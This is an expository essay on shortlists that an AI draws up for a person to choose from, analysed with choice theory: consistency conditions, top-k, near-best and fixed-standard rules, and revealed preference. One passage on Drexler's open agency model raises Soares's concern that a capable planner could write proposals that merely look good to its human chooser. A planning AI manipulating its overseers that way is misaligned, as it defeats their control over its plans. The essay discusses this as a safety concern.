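# Human Choice from AI-Proposed Shortlists and the Consistency of the Combined Process

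## What it means for an AI to propose and a person to choose

In many decisions now, an AI system narrows a large set of options to a few, and a person picks one of them. A doctor may see four candidate diagnoses out of several hundred, and a recruiter may see ten applications out of six hundred. A programmer may get three versions of a change from a coding agent and keep one. AI safety researchers are interested in this arrangement because the AI does most of the searching while a person makes the final choice.

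How much the last word is worth depends on both steps, so each needs a name. The *menu*, A, is the full set of options available before any narrowing. The *shortlist*, S(A), is the part of the menu that the AI shows to the person. The person, or *chooser*, picks one option from it, h(S(A)). Together the two steps make a single rule that runs from menus to final picks, the *combined choice*:

c(A) = h(S(A))

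Suppose a family asks an AI assistant for a holiday cottage. Five are free that week, the assistant shows two, and the family takes the one by the sea. Neither the assistant nor the family chose one cottage from five, because the assistant only narrowed the five to two and the family saw only those two. But from outside the result looks like a choice of one from five, and c describes it that way.

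The length of the list affects how much of the decision is left to the person. If S(A) holds a single option, the AI has decided, and if S(A) is the entire menu, h decides alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) covers this range with a single threshold λ between 0 and 1. The paper deals with classification, where an expert has to find the correct label for a case and the system offers a set of possible labels, whose size depends on λ. At 0 the expert sees only the label that the system ranks highest, and at 1 the expert sees every label.

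Work on classification uses slightly different notation. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) writes the shortlist as S(x), because the possible labels stay the same while the features x change from case to case. Choice theory, the study of which patterns of choice are consistent, usually holds the situation fixed and varies the menu A, so the shortlist is S(A). The formula also simplifies the chooser by letting the pick depend only on which options are on the list. Real people also respond to order and wording, and may pick differently when they are tired.

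### Approval, recommendation and deferral

Choosing from a shortlist is easily confused with other designs that involve a person, such as *approval*, in which the AI makes one proposal and the person accepts or refuses it. In *Plan Mode*, a feature of the code editor Cursor, an agent reads the existing code, asks clarifying questions and writes one plan, which the user reviews and edits before building from it. Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its model Claude describes a simpler version, in which the user types y or n before Claude creates or deletes a file. Even if you treat approval as a shortlist of two, the proposal and doing nothing, the person has no other plan to compare with the proposal, so a mediocre plan will pass as long as it is better than doing nothing.

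With *recommendation*, the person sees every option and the AI marks one of them. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, with an AI suggesting a category on a standard reporting scale for each one. The radiologists could still choose any category, but their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong. So an AI can sway a decision even when the person sees every option, and with a shortlist it can also leave options out.

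In *deferral*, the AI decides some cases itself and passes the others to a person. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that checks applications and refers those where the income records conflict with what the applicant declared. Either the AI or the person decides each case, without choosing from a shortlist the other drew up. The handover is the weak point, because automated systems often cannot reliably assess the limits of their own competence, so unusual cases may never reach a person.

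Products combine these arrangements. When a user sets several agents to work on the same task, Cursor evaluates all the runs and recommends one, with a comment explaining why. The user gets both a shortlist and a recommendation, and could accept the recommendation without comparing the runs.

### Strict lists and advisory lists

A *strict list* is a shortlist the person must choose from, while an *advisory list* also lets them choose something that isn't on it. For example, a waiter who reads out the three dishes left in the kitchen gives you a strict list, and a friend who suggests three good dishes while you have the menu gives you an advisory one.

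The formula c(A) = h(S(A)) is exact only when the list is strict. When the list is advisory, the person can pick anything on the menu, so their rule becomes h(S(A), A), which depends on both the list and whatever they can see of the rest of the menu.

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* argues that if experts cannot choose outside the machine's list, good results no longer depend on their developing a sense of when to trust it. In an experiment reported in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), participants gave more correct answers with these strict lists than with advisory ones, which they could overrule. Every case in that experiment had a correct answer, though, which is not true of many decisions.

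In software, a small design decision can determine whether a list is strict or advisory. When Claude needs direction from a user, it can ask one to four multiple-choice questions, each with two to four options. Anthropic's documentation says these options "won't always cover what users want" and explains how developers can add an "Other" choice that accepts free text. An application that offers only the given options has a strict list. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, has a similar tool. Its instructions, *ASK USER TOOL DESCRIPTION*, say that "Other" is available on every multiple-choice question, so the tool's lists are always advisory.

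An "Other" box gives the user little freedom, however, because they have to think of the missing option unaided, and people who could do that easily would have less need of the AI. A recruiter with an advisory list has more freedom because they can read the rejected applications.

### Three rules for making the list

An AI that scores every option still needs a rule for where to cut. Write u(x) for the score it gives to option x.

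A *fixed-standard rule* shows every option x in the menu A whose score u(x) is at least a set threshold t, whatever the other options are. For example, a letting site might show every flat that scores at least 75 out of 100 for a tenant's needs. The list may be very long or empty.

Under a *top-k rule*, the AI shows the k options it ranks highest. A route planner that always displays three routes follows this rule with k = 3, so it displays three even when every road is jammed.

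A *near-best rule* shows every option x on the menu A whose score u(x) is within a set margin m of max u, the highest score in A. That is, it shows all x in A with u(x) ≥ max u − m. A travel site does this if it lists every ticket within £20 of the cheapest. The list is never empty, and it contains only one option when that option scores more than m above all the others.

The rules can give the same result on one menu and different results on the next. For example, four flats, W, X, Y and Z, might have scores of 91, 88, 79 and 64, and then a fifth, V, might come on the market with a score of 97.

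| Rule | Shortlist from W, X, Y, Z | Shortlist once V arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-standard, bar at 75 | W, X, Y | V, W, X, Y |
| Top-k, with k = 2 | W, X | V, W |
| Near-best, margin of 5 | W, X | V |

Flat X scores 88 before and after, so the tenant still sees it under the fixed-standard rule. The other two rules remove it from the shortlist because the competing flats have changed, and a tenant who would have preferred X to V can't choose it.

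### Where people already choose this way

The EDPS names diagnosis, recruitment and financial investment as fields where software that filters options can steer or constrain a decision before the responsible person makes it, in ways that are not always apparent. In these fields, the options exist independently of the AI. If an employer has six hundred applications in a database, for example, an auditor could go through them afterwards to see whom the shortlist left out.

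AI agents that offer plans are newer and differ on this point. In June 2025 OpenAI enabled its coding agent Codex to produce several responses to one task at once (Gülen, 2025, *ChatGPT Codex now offers multiple code options per task*). The company's announcement, quoted in the forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, presented the feature as a way to "explore possible solutions and pick the best approach". Claude's multiple-choice questions do something similar earlier in the process. A user who asks for help with a mobile app may have to choose between a cross-platform and a native design before Claude proposes a plan.

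The menu A here is presumably every program the model could have written for the task, a set nobody could list. The model narrows this menu as it generates, so there are no rejected programs to inspect. The notation still applies, but one has to reason about A indirectly, for instance by running the model many more times and looking at what else it produces.

### The open agency model

Eric Drexler made the fullest case for building powerful AI around this division of labour in his *open agency model*, which he set out in 2023 while at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. He contrasts it with the unitary agent, a single system that has its own goals, forms plans that may be unreadable to anyone else, and acts on them, possibly against human opposition. Much of the older writing on AI risk assumes such a system. Drexler proposes to split its functions among separate roles. Generative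 models receive a goal as a prompt and write varied plans, most of which are discarded. Other models criticise and compare the plans. Further systems carry out the selected plan in bounded steps with budgets and schedules, and the results of monitoring are used to revise the plans. Drexler has in mind projects like building a factory or developing a drug, but travel planning follows the same pattern, with making the reservations as the bounded task.

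The follow-up essay *Role Architectures* says that "choice is a human function", with AI helping to evaluate and explain. In the notation above, the generators and critics produce S(A) together, the person supplies h, and the process repeats as results come in.

Several reasons support this. A model that takes its goals from prompts has no lasting goal that would make it resist when people change their minds. Plans have to be legible to the systems that will carry them out, so people may be able to read them too, and they have good reason to reject a plan that is badly explained. *Role Architectures* gives the most weight to fault tolerance. If each proposal carries limited stakes and people can revise the work as it proceeds, the AI systems need only do roughly what is wanted most of the time. Drexler's more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds an analogy with human institutions,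 in which planning teams generate alternatives, decision-makers choose, and operational units execute within a defined scope.

These are mostly reasons for separating proposing from choosing and choosing from acting. They do less to explain why a human should do the choosing. Drexler grants that large, arbitrarily capable models could in principle fill any or all of the roles, so the architecture would also work with an AI as the chooser. The case for a human chooser rests on the idea that people should hold authority and accountability for consequential decisions. That seems a good reason, but it concerns who ought to decide, not whether the person decides well.

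The best-known objection is older than the open agency model. In July 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized Drexler's earlier proposal to divide AI into separate services, though he warned that his summary of Drexler's view might be unfair. Soares argued that either the services lack what is essential to intelligence and are too weak to matter, or one of them has enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem within that service. The planner is the most obvious candidate. A system that can design a factory better than any engineer can presumably also predict how people will react to the design, so a planner with aims of its own could write proposals that merely look good to the chooser.

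Drexler answers both halves of Soares's dilemma. The components need not be weak, because the model divides roles among them without dividing competence. On the danger of a capable planner, *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that bounded tasks do not lead to open-ended ambitions, and that competing planners, critics and monitors with adversarial roles would find it hard to collude. How reassuring this is depends on facts about the models. *Role Architectures* concedes that language models can easily slip into playing deceptive or power-seeking characters. Critics that share a planner's training may also share its blind spots. Soares's dilemma does not show that the design must fail, but it does show that the chooser's protection depends on the quality of the list, since a person who must pick from three bad plans will pick a bad one.

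Commenters on *The Open Agency Model* also questioned how much a human pick can accomplish. Choosing one option from n conveys at most log₂ n bits of information about what the person wants. One commenter made the very generous assumption that people could read four billion proposals. Picking the best would still convey only 32 bits, or four bytes, while a serious plan runs to thousands of bytes. If people instead read the same proposals in pairs and picked the better one in each pair, they would convey two billion bits. By this measure, a user who picks one of four options in a question from Claude conveys two bits.

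The arithmetic is right, so selection alone cannot shape the details of a plan. That has to happen through the prompt or rounds of feedback. But stopping a plan takes far less information than writing one, so the person's choice can still work as a safeguard, provided they recognise the bad plan and have something better on the list. Another commenter pointed out that designers could add the same human gatekeeping to a unitary agent. If so, the step from S(A) to h(S(A)) deserves study whichever architecture developers adopt.

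### Three questions about the combined choice

If we treat the two steps as one rule c, we can ask about the pair what we would ask about any decision-maker: whether its choices are consistent, who decides the outcome, and how good the outcome is compared with what the person or the AI would have chosen alone. The tenant who no longer sees flat X once V becomes available has fixed tastes, and the AI has fixed scores, but their combined choices may still be inconsistent from one menu to the next. A recruiter who interviews ten of 600 applicants makes the final choice, but only after the software has rejected the other 590. We can eventually check a diagnosis against the patient's true condition, but a plan to build a factory has no correct answer to check against, and we even have to argue for what to measure.

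## Consistency conditions and how shortlisting breaks them

Economists test whether choices are consistent by changing the menu and seeing whether the pick changes as expected. If a tenant picks the flat by the park out of five, and one of the other four comes off the market, we expect the tenant to pick the flat by the park again. Four conditions formalize such expectations. They apply to rules that pick one option, like the combined choice c, and to rules that keep several, like the shortlist S. A shortlist can meet a condition that the combined choice built on it fails, so let C stand for any rule that takes a menu A and returns a non-empty subset C(A).

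### The four conditions

*Contraction consistency*, the economist Amartya Sen's property α, requires that if x is in C(A), and B is a smaller menu taken from A that still contains x, then x is also in C(B). For example, the tallest pupil in a school is also the tallest in their own class.

*Expansion consistency*, Sen's property γ, requires that if x is in both C(A) and C(B), it is also in C(A ∪ B), where A ∪ B is the two menus merged. For example, someone who is the tallest member of each of two clubs is also the tallest in the two clubs together.

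In *Choice Functions and Revealed Preference* (1971), Sen showed that a rule meeting both conditions works by pairwise comparison: there is some relation "x beats y", and C(A) consists of the options that nothing else in A beats. As *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) points out, the relation must contain no cycles for the rule to work on every finite menu.

The *weak axiom of revealed preference* is stricter. It requires that if two menus A and B both contain x and y, with x in C(A) and y in C(B), then x must also be in C(B). So a rule that chooses x when y is available cannot choose y and reject x when both are on another menu. A rule that meets the weak axiom on every menu follows a single ranking of the options, possibly with ties, and chooses the highest-ranked options on each menu.

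*Path independence* is about splitting the work up. Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, gave several sets of axioms for it. In symbols,

C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B))

A panel with too many applications might divide them into two piles, select from each, and then select again from those it kept. If its rule is path independent, the panel ends up with the same applicants as if it had selected from all the applications at once, however it divided them.

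### One pick, one ranking

When a rule returns a single option, contraction consistency guarantees that it follows a ranking. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) give a short proof in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*. The converse also holds because the best option on a menu is still the best after other options are removed.

For the other direction, suppose c meets the condition on every menu. Let a₁ be c's pick from the full set of options, a₂ its pick from what remains after a₁ is removed, and so on until no options are left. This produces a ranking a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. Take any menu A, and let aₘ be the member of A that comes earliest in the ranking. c picked aₘ from the set {aₘ, …, aₙ}, which contains all of A, so by contraction consistency it also picks aₘ from A.

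That is a demanding standard. With three options there are 24 possible single-pick rules, and only six of them follow a ranking.

The weak axiom and path independence are the same requirement as contraction consistency when c picks a single option. If c broke the weak axiom, it would pick x from one menu and y from another, with both options on both menus. Contraction consistency would then force it to pick both x and y from the pair {x, y}, which is impossible for a single-pick rule. *Problem Set 3*, a sheet of worked exercises on Ariel Rubinstein's website, gives an argument for path independence. Suppose the pick from A lies in a smaller menu B. If we split A into B and the remainder, path independence requires the final pick to be the winner of one of these batches. It isn't in the remainder, so it must be the winner from B, as contraction consistency requires.

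Only expansion consistency is weaker here, because a rule that picks one option can meet it and still choose in a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. "Consistent" can therefore have a single meaning for the combined choice, which is that the person and the AI together choose as if they were following one ranking.

There can be good reasons to break these conditions. Osborne and Rubinstein repeat a story from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa about a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who prefers the salmon to the steak. When the waiter mentions that there are also snails and frog's legs, the diner, who detests both, switches to the steak because a kitchen that offers such things can probably cook steak well. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, went further and argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as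 the chooser's aims.

The examples below avoid this complication by giving the person and the AI fixed rankings that don't depend on the menu, so any inconsistency in the combined choice must come from how the process joins those rankings. Fixed rankings are a plausible assumption for small menus. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) analysed two experiments in which people chose repeatedly from menus drawn from four or five options, and most subjects' choices fitted a single ranking perfectly.

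### The top-2 rule

Suppose four people, a, b, c and d, apply for a job. The AI ranks them in that order and shows the hiring manager the top two. If the manager saw all four, she would rank them d, c, b, a.

| Applicants | Shortlist | Manager's pick |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | a, b | b |
| b, c, d | b, c | c |
| a, d | a, d | d |
| b, d | b, d | d |
| c, d | c, d | d |

When all four candidates are available, b gets the job. The process breaks contraction consistency because, if a withdraws, the job goes to c even though b is still available and neither ranking has changed.

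The combined choice also breaks expansion consistency. Applicant d beats each of the others one at a time, but when all four are on the menu, the manager never sees d. The same thing can happen with three applicants. The manager picks d from {a, d} and from {b, d}, but from {a, b, d} she sees only a and b, and picks b.

Splitting the applicants into batches also changes the result. If the process runs separately on {a, b} and {c, d}, the winners are b and d, and the manager then picks d. There are seven ways to divide four applicants into two batches, and none of them ends with b, the pick from the full menu. The three even splits end with d, as does putting d in a batch alone. Putting a, b or c in a batch alone ends with c.

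The manager's ranking is the exact reverse of the AI's, so she always picks the applicant on the list whom the AI ranks second. *Problem Set 3* uses the same rule, choosing the second best, as an example of a procedure that fails path independence. Here the rule is neither the AI's criterion nor the manager's, since the AI favours a and the manager favours d.

Much milder disagreement has the same effect. Under a top-2 rule, the AI removes nothing from a menu of two, so the person alone decides every pair. From any larger menu, a consistent rule must pick the option that wins all its pairs, which is the person's favourite. So the combined choice is consistent only if the AI's shortlist includes the person's favourite on every menu, in which case the shortlist never changes the outcome. The same argument works for any top-k rule with k of at least two.

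For a ranking to be safe in this sense, the person's favourite must be among the AI's top two. Once that option is removed, the person's next favourite must be among the AI's top two of those remaining, and so on. This leaves two possibilities at each step until only one option is left, so with n options, 2ⁿ⁻¹ of the n! rankings are safe. For four options this is 8 out of 24, and for ten it is 512 out of 3,628,800, or about one in 7,000.

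The count shows how little disagreement is enough to make inconsistent choices possible. It doesn't measure how often a real manager would choose inconsistently, because people and AI systems agree far more than random rankings would, and a person with an unsafe ranking may still choose consistently on most of the menus that come up.

Shortlists that contain one option or every option avoid inconsistency, because only one party's ranking then determines the choice. Inconsistency appears only with shortlists of intermediate length, where both parties influence the choice. Bajraj and Ülkü (2015), in *Choosing two finalists and the winner*, worked out exactly which patterns of choices can result when one ranking selects the top two options and a second ranking picks between them. They left longer lists as an open question.

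### The near-best rule

Like a top-2 rule, a near-best rule can produce a cycle, even though it does not cut the list at an arbitrary, fixed length.

Suppose a coding agent has written three fixes for a bug and scored them a = 1.00, b = 0.85 and c = 0.70. It shows the programmer every fix that scores within 0.20 of the best one on the menu. The programmer gives readability more weight than the scoring does, and prefers c to b and b to a.

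- From a and b, the cut-off is 0.80. Both fixes appear, and the programmer picks b.
- From b and c, the cut-off falls to 0.65. Both appear, and the programmer picks c.
- From a and c, the cut-off is 0.80 again. Only a appears, so the pick is a.

So b beats a, c beats b, and a beats c. No ranking can produce these three picks, even though the AI's scores and the programmer's tastes are each consistent. When all three fixes are available, the AI lists a and b, and the programmer picks b. If someone then rules out a because it breaks another part of the program, the programmer picks c.

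The choices form a cycle because the margin treats fixes with close scores as tied. The AI shows both fixes when the options are a and b, or b and c. The programmer breaks these ties in favour of the lower-scoring fix, choosing b over a and c over b. But a scores far enough above c that the AI shows only a when those two are the options, so the programmer has to choose a over c.

Akgün and Gerasimou use a three-option example with the same pattern of picks and apply the *rational shortlist method* to it. In this model, which Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti published in 2007, a chooser first discards every option that another one beats on one criterion, then chooses among the rest using a different criterion. Here an option is discarded if another scores more than 0.20 higher, and this rule separates only a and c.

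This kind of result is familiar in voting theory. Under Arrow's impossibility theorem, no method of combining several people's rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that the group's choices follow a single ranking.

The near-best rule still preserves more consistency than the top-2 rule, because its combined choice always meets expansion consistency. Suppose the person picks x from A and also from B. Then x scores within the margin of the best option in each menu, so it is on the list for A ∪ B. Anything else on that list was also on the list for A or for B, where the person passed it over for x, so the person picks x again. It follows that an option that wins all its pairs also wins on the full menu, unlike applicant d, who won every pair but was not chosen from the full menu. In the programmer's case, no option wins all its pairs.

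### Where the fault comes in

One might suspect that the shortlists themselves are erratic, but as shortlists both rules are path independent.

Under a top-k rule, an option in the overall top k has fewer than k options ranked above it in the whole menu. It therefore has fewer than k above it in its own batch and survives the first round. All of the overall top k reach the second round, where they are again the top k. Under a near-best rule, the option with the highest score overall survives its batch, so the second round uses the same cut-off as a single round on the full menu. Any option above that cut-off was also within the margin of the best in its own batch, so it reaches the second round too.

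An AI can narrow 600 applications to ten by taking the top ten from each of six batches of a hundred, and then the top ten of those sixty. The recruiter sees the same list as if the AI had compared all 600 together. As long as the recruiter picks only once, at the end, the batches don't affect who gets the job.

Problems start when the person picks within each batch. The programmer with three fixes could compare two of them first and then compare the winner with the third. If the first pair is a and b, b wins and then loses to c. If the first pair is b and c, c wins and then loses to a. If the first pair is a and c, a wins and then loses to b. Any of the three fixes can win, so the order of the comparisons decides the outcome. An opponent might exploit this cycle, but the order could just as easily depend on which fix finished running first.

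Some of this sensitivity arises even without shortlists. If a person is indifferent between three options and picks at random, each has a one in three chance. If the same person first chooses between two of them, and then between the winner and the third, the third option's chance rises to one in two. Ahn, Echenique and Saito note in *On path independent stochastic choice* that path independence is incompatible with continuous choice, and propose a weaker version that is compatible. But the programmer above has a firm ranking, so batches would never change her pick if she saw every option at each stage.

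A theorem from Aizerman and Malishevski (1981) helps to explain why a consistent shortlisting rule and a consistent person can together make inconsistent choices. In *General theory of best variants choice*, they wanted to go beyond rules that compare options in pairs. Their theorem, as UCI Social Sciences (2019) summarises it, is that a set of rankings can account for any path-independent rule on a finite set of options. One can picture such a rule as a panel in which each member nominates the available option they rank highest, and the nominees form the shortlist.

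The near-best list in the programmer's case needs a panel of two, with one member ranking the fixes b, a, c and the other a, c, b. They nominate a and b from all three fixes, both b and c when those are the only options, and only a when the options are a and c. These are the same lists that the margin of 0.20 produced. The top-2 list of applicants needs a panel of three, with rankings b, c, d, a; a, c, d, b; and a, b, d, c.

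Lahiri's *A Consequence of Chernoff and Outcasting* gives a simpler proof of the theorem. It also notes that path independence is equivalent to the combination of two simpler properties. These are contraction consistency, which Lahiri calls Chernoff's axiom, and "outcasting", which means that removing options that weren't shortlisted doesn't change the shortlist.

When an option on the panel's shortlist becomes unavailable, every other nominee stays on the list, as contraction consistency requires. But the members who had nominated the missing option now nominate something else, and the person may like the new nominee best. For example, when applicant a withdraws, b stays on the list, but c joins it, and the manager prefers c. The combined choice is consistent only if options that join the list when the menu shrinks never displace an earlier pick that is still available.

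### A fixed standard restores consistency

A fixed-standard rule can leave the shortlist empty, so it needs a fallback. If the AI shows the whole menu when no option meets the standard, the combined choice is fully consistent, whatever the person's ranking.

The combined choice follows a single ranking on every menu. This ranking places every option that passes the bar above every option that fails, and keeps the person's own order within each group. If any option on the menu passes, the person sees only the passing options and picks their favourite, which is the menu's top option in the new ranking. If none passes, the person sees the whole menu, and their favourite is again the top option.

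Of the four flats in the earlier example, W, X and Y pass the bar and Z fails it. A tenant who would rank them Z, Y, X, W ends up choosing as if the ranking were Y, X, W, Z, because the tenant sees Z only when every flat that passes has gone. When flat V arrives, the tenant's pick changes only if the tenant prefers V to Y. The pair now chooses consistently, but by a ranking that isn't the tenant's, and if the bar is a bad one, the pair will be wrong in the same way each time.

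Osborne and Rubinstein prove a result of the same form about an employer who interviews candidates in alphabetical order and hires the first who is good enough, or the last one if nobody is. These choices follow a ranking that puts the good candidates first, in alphabetical order, and then the others in reverse alphabetical order.

To be consistent, a shortlisting rule with a cutoff must apply the same cutoff to every menu. *Problem Set 3* compares two rules. The first keeps the options in the top half of everything that could ever be on a menu, and returns the whole menu if there are none. Its cutoff is fixed, and it meets the weak axiom. The second keeps the top half of the current menu. From five options a, b, c, d and e, in descending order of score, it keeps a, b and c. Removing the weaker options d and e makes it drop c as well, leaving only a and b.

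A top-half list is therefore worse behaved than a top-k or near-best list, because it breaks contraction consistency before the person has picked anything. It also fails path independence. If the AI applies the rule to {a, b, c} and {d, e} separately, and then to the combined results, the person sees a, b and d instead of a, b and c. Similarly, an employer who asks each regional office for the top half of its applicants, and then takes the top half of those, might well drop someone a single pass would have kept.

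Shortlists keep the combined choice consistent for every person with a fixed ranking exactly when the shortlists themselves satisfy the weak axiom. Suppose they do, and a person picks x from the list for one menu and y from the list for another, where both menus contain both options. By the weak axiom, x and y were on both lists, so the person chose x over y once and y over x the other time, which is impossible with a fixed ranking. Conversely, suppose the shortlists violate the weak axiom, so that menus A and B both contain x and y, x is on the list for A, and y is on the list for B but x is not. A person who ranks x first and y second then picks x from A and y from B, which makes the combined choice inconsistent.

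The combined choice is consistent if the AI's shortlists satisfy the weak axiom, but path independence alone is not enough. Under a rule that satisfies the weak axiom, the AI in effect gives each option a grade that doesn't depend on the menu and shows every option with the best grade available. A single bar gives two grades, pass and fail, and a designer can add more. If nothing passes, the AI could show only the option with the highest score, and the combined choice would still be consistent. If it showed the top two instead, the problem with applicants a to d would return among the options that fail.

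Grades, however, can treat equal gaps in score differently. In the example of the three fixes, if scores from 0.80 upwards form one grade and scores from 0.60 to 0.80 form the next, the programmer picks b from a and b, b from b and c, a from a and c, and b from all three. These choices fit the ranking b, a, c, so the cycle is gone. But the AI hides c when the menu is b and c, while it shows b next to a, although the gap is 0.15 in both cases. A near-best rule treats equal gaps equally but can produce cycles. For most uses, grades seem better, provided that the boundaries fall where the scores separate good options from bad ones.

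### Advisory lists can break it too

The problem remains even if the person can choose from outside the list. *Problem Set 3* includes a procedure that fits a common way of using an AI's advice. The AI suggests its top-ranked option. The person accepts it if it meets their own standard, and otherwise searches the whole menu and takes their favourite.

Suppose the AI ranks three options in the order x, y, z, while the person values them at 1, 2 and 3 points and accepts anything worth at least 2. When all three are available, the AI suggests x, and the person rejects it, looks through the rest and takes z. When x is unavailable, the AI suggests y, and the person accepts it without looking further. Removing x, which the person would never have accepted, therefore changes the choice from z to y. The person does better with the worse suggestion because rejecting it leads them to look through the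 other options.

Applying the test to the AI's score instead restores consistency. Suppose the person accepts the AI's top option whenever the AI's score for it reaches some fixed level, and otherwise ignores the AI and picks their own favourite from the menu. *Problem Set 3* shows that this procedure follows a ranking. Options at or above the level come first, in the AI's order, and the others follow in the person's order. But the person becomes more consistent only by giving up part of the decision, since they no longer judge the AI's suggestion when its score is high.

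### A list that never drops anything

A tenant whose shortlist dropped flat X when V came on the market might want a simpler guarantee, that adding options to the menu never removes an option the AI would already show. In symbols, if A is part of B, then S(A) is part of S(B). But an AI that always meets this guarantee, and always shows a non-empty part of the menu, must show the whole menu. For any option x in A, the list for the one-option menu {x} can only be {x}, so the guarantee puts x in S(A). This holds for every x in A, so S(A) = A.

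Excluding menus with one option, where there is nothing to filter, still leaves the AI little room to hide options. Suppose the guarantee applies only to menus of at least ten options, and the AI hides ten of 600 applicants. Those ten form a menu of their own, from which the AI must show at least one. The guarantee then requires it to show that applicant from the full 600 as well, which contradicts the assumption that it hid all ten. So the AI can hide at most nine applicants.

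Kops and Tsakas (2026) reach the same conclusion with a different model in *Choice via AI*. Their AI recommends one option from a menu, but may first misread the menu by leaving out options or adding ones that aren't on it. For example, a request for an economics paper might return one from a political science journal. They call the reading "monotonic" if every option the AI includes stays included when the menu grows, which is the tenant's guarantee. They call it "grounded" if it includes only options that are on the menu. They prove that if the reading is both monotonic and grounded, the AI must be reading every menu exactly as it is.

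Any list that narrows the menu must therefore drop some options when others arrive, and designers can only control which ones. If the AI shows every flat that passes a fixed bar, and the whole menu when none pass, it would show flat Z, which fails, if Z were the only flat available, and drop it once Y, which passes, arrived. It would never drop a flat that passes. A top-k rule can drop any option except the one with the highest score, however good that option is, if enough options with higher scores arrive. A near-best rule can do the same if a single option arrives with a high enough score.

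## What final choices reveal about the person and the AI

Someone who sees only a person's final picks can easily misread them. In the earlier hiring example, the manager ranks b third among four applicants but picks b because the AI never showed her the two she likes better. An observer might conclude that she likes b best. Economists call inferring a preference from a pick *revealed preference*, and the inference is valid only if the chooser considered every option.

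People's final choices are much more informative, to an auditor or to a training process that adjusts a model to fit those choices, if the system records its shortlists. Without those records, any conclusion depends on an assumption about how the AI made the lists, and different assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions from the same choices.

### Two fixed criteria

Manzini and Mariotti, in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (2007), wanted to explain why people in experiments so often choose in cycles. In one study they cite, 64 percent of subjects produced at least one cycle among just three options. Their *rational shortlist method*, which came up earlier in connection with the programmer's three fixes, applies two criteria in a fixed order:

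c(A) = max(max(A; P₁); P₂)

Here max(A; P) means the options in A that nothing else in A beats under criterion P, so P₁ determines the shortlist and P₂ determines the choice from it. Both criteria must stay the same across menus. Each must also be asymmetric, meaning that if x beats y, y doesn't beat x. P₁ can still leave many pairs of options uncompared.

Manzini and Mariotti proved that a single-pick rule works this way exactly when it satisfies expansion consistency and *Weak WARP*, a milder form of the weak axiom. Suppose a tenant picks flat X when only X and Y are available, and picks X again from ten flats that include Y. Weak WARP then forbids the tenant from picking Y from any selection of those ten that includes both X and Y. A larger menu may give the tenant a reason to reject X, but if none of the ten flats does, no selection from them can.

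The near-best rule fits this model because whether one score is more than m above another doesn't depend on the menu. A top-k rule doesn't fit, because no fixed criterion can reproduce its lists. With applicants a, b and c, a top-2 rule removes c, but it keeps c when the only other applicant is a or b. The final picks can also reveal this failure, as when applicant d won every pair but lost on the full menu. That can't happen under the rational shortlist method, because neither criterion can remove an option that wins all its pairs.

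When a person's final choices are inconsistent, an observer could work out whether the AI follows a near-best rule or a top-k rule by checking whether the person's picks from pairs form a cycle. Geng and Ozbay (2019), in *Choice with Limited Capacity*, proved that if these picks contain no cycle, expansion consistency is equivalent to the weak axiom. Near-best rules always meet expansion consistency, so whenever they produce inconsistent choices, some of the picks from pairs must form a cycle. Top-k rules with k of at least two never produce such a cycle, because they show every pair in full.

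The observer could even work out k. Geng and Ozbay define a *threshold capacity* as one less than the size of the smallest menu where the pick contradicts the picks from pairs. If a top-k rule ever changes the outcome, its threshold capacity is k. If the AI hides the person's favourite on some menu, it would also hide it on a menu of only that favourite and the top k options, so a contradiction appears on a menu of k + 1 options. It can't appear on a smaller menu because the person sees those in full.

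These tests require someone whose tastes stay the same to choose from a great many menus. Six hundred applicants form 179,700 pairs, and no recruiter will choose from every pair. The theorems are therefore more useful for showing what conclusions the evidence could support than for practical testing.

### When a changed pick reveals a preference

Often the observer doesn't know the AI's rule but can assume it has a certain property. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) study people who choose the best of the options they consider, such as shoppers who never look past the first page of search results. They assume that removing an option the person hadn't considered doesn't change which other options the person considers. They call a rule with this property an *attention filter*, and Freer and Nosratabadi (2022) regard the idea behind it as fundamental to inattention.

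If we treat the shortlist as the set of considered options, this is the property Lahiri calls outcasting. Top-k rules, near-best rules, and fixed-standard rules that show the whole menu when nothing passes all have it. A top-half rule doesn't, as the earlier example with five options showed.

Under this property, an observer can infer a preference whenever removing an unpicked option changes the pick. Suppose the person picks x, but picks something else once y is unavailable. The shortlist must have changed, which happens only if y was on it, so the person saw y and preferred x.

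In the example of the three fixes, the programmer picks b from a, b and c. When a is ruled out, she picks c. Ruling out a changed her pick, so a was on the original shortlist and she prefers b to a. When c is ruled out instead, she still picks b, which reveals nothing about c. She might like c best but not have been shown it when all three fixes were available, which is what happened in this example. Or she might like c least and have picked it only because the AI hid b when a was ruled out. Akgün and Gerasimou count 11 combinations of a ranking and an attention filter that fit this pattern of picks.

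Even this partial knowledge can correct a natural mistake about what someone prefers. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a supermarket where a customer visits only the first aisle, which holds two products. The shop always puts y and z there if it has them, and it never puts x in the same aisle as y. The customer therefore never buys x when y is in stock, and an observer might wrongly conclude that she prefers y. She picks z when all four products, x, y, z and t, are available. When y sells out, she switches to x, which shows that she prefers z to y. When z sells out too, she switches to t, which shows that she prefers x to z and therefore also to y.

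*When more is less* (Lleras, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2017) studies people who overlook good options because there are too many. It assumes a *competition filter*, which means that an option the person considers on a large menu is also considered on any smaller menu that contains it. This is contraction consistency applied to the list, and it supports a different inference. The programmer picked b from all three fixes, so b was on that list and must also have been on the list when only b and c were available. She picked c from those two, so she prefers c to b.

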